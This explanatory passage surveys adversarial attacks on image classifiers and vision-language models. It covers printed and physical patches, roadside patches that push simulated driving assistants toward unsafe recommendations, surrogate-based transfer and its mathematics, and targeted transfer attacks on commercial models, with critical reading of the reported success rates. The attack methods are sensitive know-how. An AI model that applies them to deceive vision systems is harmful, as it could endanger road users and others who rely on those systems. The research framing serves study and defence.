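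The test's main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and the attack fools it on 60 of those 80. If the model gives the correct label for 15 of the 60 photographs, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. An attack meant to produce the label "ostrich" still counts as surviving if the model gives the photograph another wrong label, such as "crane", even though the attack missed its target.

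A year later, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks. Moving the camera back can weaken a perturbation because each camera pixel averages a larger area of the printed picture. If the picture is 224 pixels wide in the camera's image at one metre, it is 56 pixels wide at four metres, so each camera pixel averages 16 printed pixels. A random pattern of +8 and −8 steps then shrinks to about 2 steps, while a patch of even colour keeps its full strength.

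The 2017 result is good evidence about perturbations computed for a single view, but not about expectation over transformation, which optimises for many views at once. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used that method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier labelled it "rifle" from most of the angles they photographed.

#### Why most physical attacks are visible

A physical attacker controls an object in the scene, not the whole picture. As with any patch, fewer pixels must produce the whole effect, so each must change more. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and camera noise can hide a change of a few steps in pixel value. The coarse patterns that survive distance and blur are also the ones people see most easily. Many attackers therefore choose something people will notice but ignore. The survey by Guesmi and colleagues covers attacks that use stickers, eyeglasses,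 T-shirts, masks and make-up.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, designed patches for clothing that make a classifier miss a person. During optimisation, they rotated each patch by up to 20° either way and scaled it to between 25% and 125% of its size. They also sheared it, varied its brightness and contrast, added noise and bent it with artificial creases. The loss penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the fine detail a camera would lose.

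Four vision transformers missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. These rates overstate the effect of the patterns themselves. The patches were 30% to 60% of the picture's size, so they could hide a person just by covering them, and a blank patch of the same size would be the proper comparison. The rates also include people the model would have missed anyway. According to one of the paper's tables, one transformer found only 68.6% of people in unaltered pictures, so nearly half of its 65.2% miss rate may have nothing to do with the patch. Another table gives the same model a much higher accuracy before the attack. The researchers pasted the patches into digital pictures, so the result does not show that a printed shirt would work.

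*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested roadside patches in a driving simulator. Three open models received images of the road from a virtual camera and recommended what the car should do. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter became visible at about 30 metres. In the other, it drove along a highway at 85 km/h, and a patch on a billboard became visible at about 80 metres. At those speeds, the car would reach either patch about three and a half seconds after it became visible.

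The patches produced the unsafe recommendation in 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames on the model they were made for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% on the other models. An occasional correct frame would therefore not have been enough to make the car respond safely. The paper's headline transfer rates of 73% to 91% are the success rate on another model divided by the success rate on the original model. For example, a patch that succeeds 80% of the time on its own model and 64% on another has a transfer rate of 80%.

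OmniDrive's average vulnerability to patches from other models was 0.81, against 0.82 for the most vulnerable model, so any isolation was negligible, although Fernandez and colleagues say its different image encoder partly isolated it from the others. The simulation varied distance and viewing angle as the car moved, but did not include the effects of printing, a dirty lens or glare.

### How a perturbation transfers

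An attacker who cannot inspect a model can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a similar model with readable parameters, and hope that it also works on the original model. Guesmi and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, but NIST uses the term differently.

The linear approximation shows what transfer depends on. Let g be the surrogate's input gradient and h the attacked model's. If the attacker takes the sign step on the surrogate, the attacked model's score rises by

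ε(sign(g₁)h₁ + … + sign(gₙ)hₙ) = ε(2p − 1)(|h₁| + … + |hₙ|),

where p is the share of the attacked model's total gradient that lies on pixels where the two models agree about the sign. Images A and B from the discussion of shared patterns can stand for two models. The pattern for A raised B's score by 0.016, while B's own pattern raised it by 0.04. The signs agree on 70% of B's weight, and 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which is the ratio of the two gains.

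At p = 0.55, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as large as white-box access would require, and at p = 0.5 the pattern has no effect on average. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, which can keep p above 0.5.

An attack's success on the surrogate shows very little about its success on other models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the share of pictures misclassified when the surrogate was Visformer-S, a vision transformer that also uses convolutions. MIM adds momentum to repeated sign steps. TGR suppresses extreme gradient values inside the surrogate, while GNS-HFA strengthens moderate ones and randomly varies the picture's fine detail.

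| Attack | Visformer-S itself | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | TNT-S (transformer) | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 99.6% | 18.5% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 6.9% |
| TGR | 100.0% | 30.3% | 66.2% | 50.4% | 11.3% |
| GNS-HFA | 99.9% | 49.1% | 81.3% | 68.4% | 34.2% |

All three attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, but on every other network in the table GNS-HFA succeeds at least 1.9 times as often as MIM. GNS-HFA also transfers better to ResNet-101, a convolutional network, than to ViT-B/16, so whether two networks are both transformers is a poor guide to how similar they are. Gao and colleagues' method improves on GNS-HFA by an average of 7.2% on other transformers and 2.3% on convolutional networks. It amplifies the coarser content of the picture, which they argue different transformers use in similar ways.

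### Causing an error and causing the chosen error

Researchers can use universal patterns to separate two effects that are often both called "transfer". One is causing mistakes on another network, and the other is making that network report the attacker's object. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the first in 2016 with untargeted patterns. Zhang and colleagues measured both in 2020 with patterns targeting "sea lion". Both teams used an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255.

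| Computed on → tested on | Untargeted pattern: label changed | "Sea lion" pattern: label wrong | "Sea lion" pattern: labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-16 | 78.3% | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-19 → VGG-16 | 73.5% | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 73.1% | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 47.0% | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| VGG-16 → GoogLeNet | 56.5% | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 36.7% | 0.01% |

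With the VGG-16 pattern added, ResNet-152 mislabelled about 37% of the pictures but labelled only 0.01% of them "sea lion". About 0.1% of ImageNet pictures show a sea lion, so the pattern seems to have made ResNet-152 less likely to apply that label.

Even the 37% overstates the pattern's effect, because it includes pictures the network would have misclassified anyway. The smaller ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet pictures without any attack, so the pattern may cause well under half of ResNet-152's errors.

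The chosen label can transfer between closely related networks. The VGG-19 pattern made VGG-16 classify 44.5% of pictures as sea lions. The VGG-16 pattern made VGG-19 do so for 13.7%, although the two networks differ by only three layers. Both rates are for a single target class, and success varied widely between targets even on the network used to compute the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks' responses to the patterns had a correlation of about 0.5 between the VGG networks but −0.11 from VGG-16 to ResNet-152.

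Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones even on the network they were computed for, and the table shows how much wider the gap is on a different network. Using many surrogates, as Huang and colleagues did with 64 CLIP-type encoders, helps because a pattern that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

### Targeted transfer to commercial models in 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested image-specific perturbations on commercial vision-language models whose parameters they could not read. They used public image encoders to compute a change to one picture that was meant to make the model describe a different picture. On 100 pairs of pictures, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, they report success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Earlier attacks that used only image encoders reached at most 45% on the two OpenAI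 models.

The next table gives the results of their other tests. The last column counts only answers that contained every keyword for the target picture.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs | 1,000 pairs, every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% | 17% |
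| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% | 51% |

The tests with 100 pairs are noisy. At 16/255, the rates for GPT-6 Luna in the paper's tables range from 58% to 76%. The test with 1,000 pairs is a better guide, and in that test the attack succeeds on the GPT-6 models a little more than half the time.

The success criterion is also lenient. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the attacked models, scored how well each answer matched the target picture, and the threshold for success was only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an answer had to contain every keyword to count, the success rate on the GPT-6 models was at most about a third as high. Many of the successes therefore mention only part of the target. That may be enough for an attacker who only needs the model to report one false object.

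An attacker without the parameters is still at a large disadvantage. With white-box access, Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3 report a randomly chosen class with an average L∞ change of about 1.5 steps. At 4 steps, transfer reached no more than 20% on four of the five models in the table. The comparison is rough because describing a picture is a different task from choosing one of 1,000 classes. Transfer works well at 16 steps, but people in the study by Zhao and colleagues could often see the change.

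Newer models have not become consistently harder to attack. In the same paper, the attack succeeded on 99% of pictures with GPT-4o and on 96% to 100% with GPT-5, well above the rates for the GPT-6 models. But the rate for Anthropic's models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different judge scored the attacks on the older models, and the researchers chose their surrogates by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which may have raised the older rates. Adding two surrogates of other kinds raised the rates on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points, so the figures in the table are not an upper limit.

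Longer reasoning did not help much either. GPT-5 was almost equally vulnerable at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. OpenAI's o3, an older model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, gave the attacker's target content in 98% of cases. In one example, o3 described the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was still close to the target.
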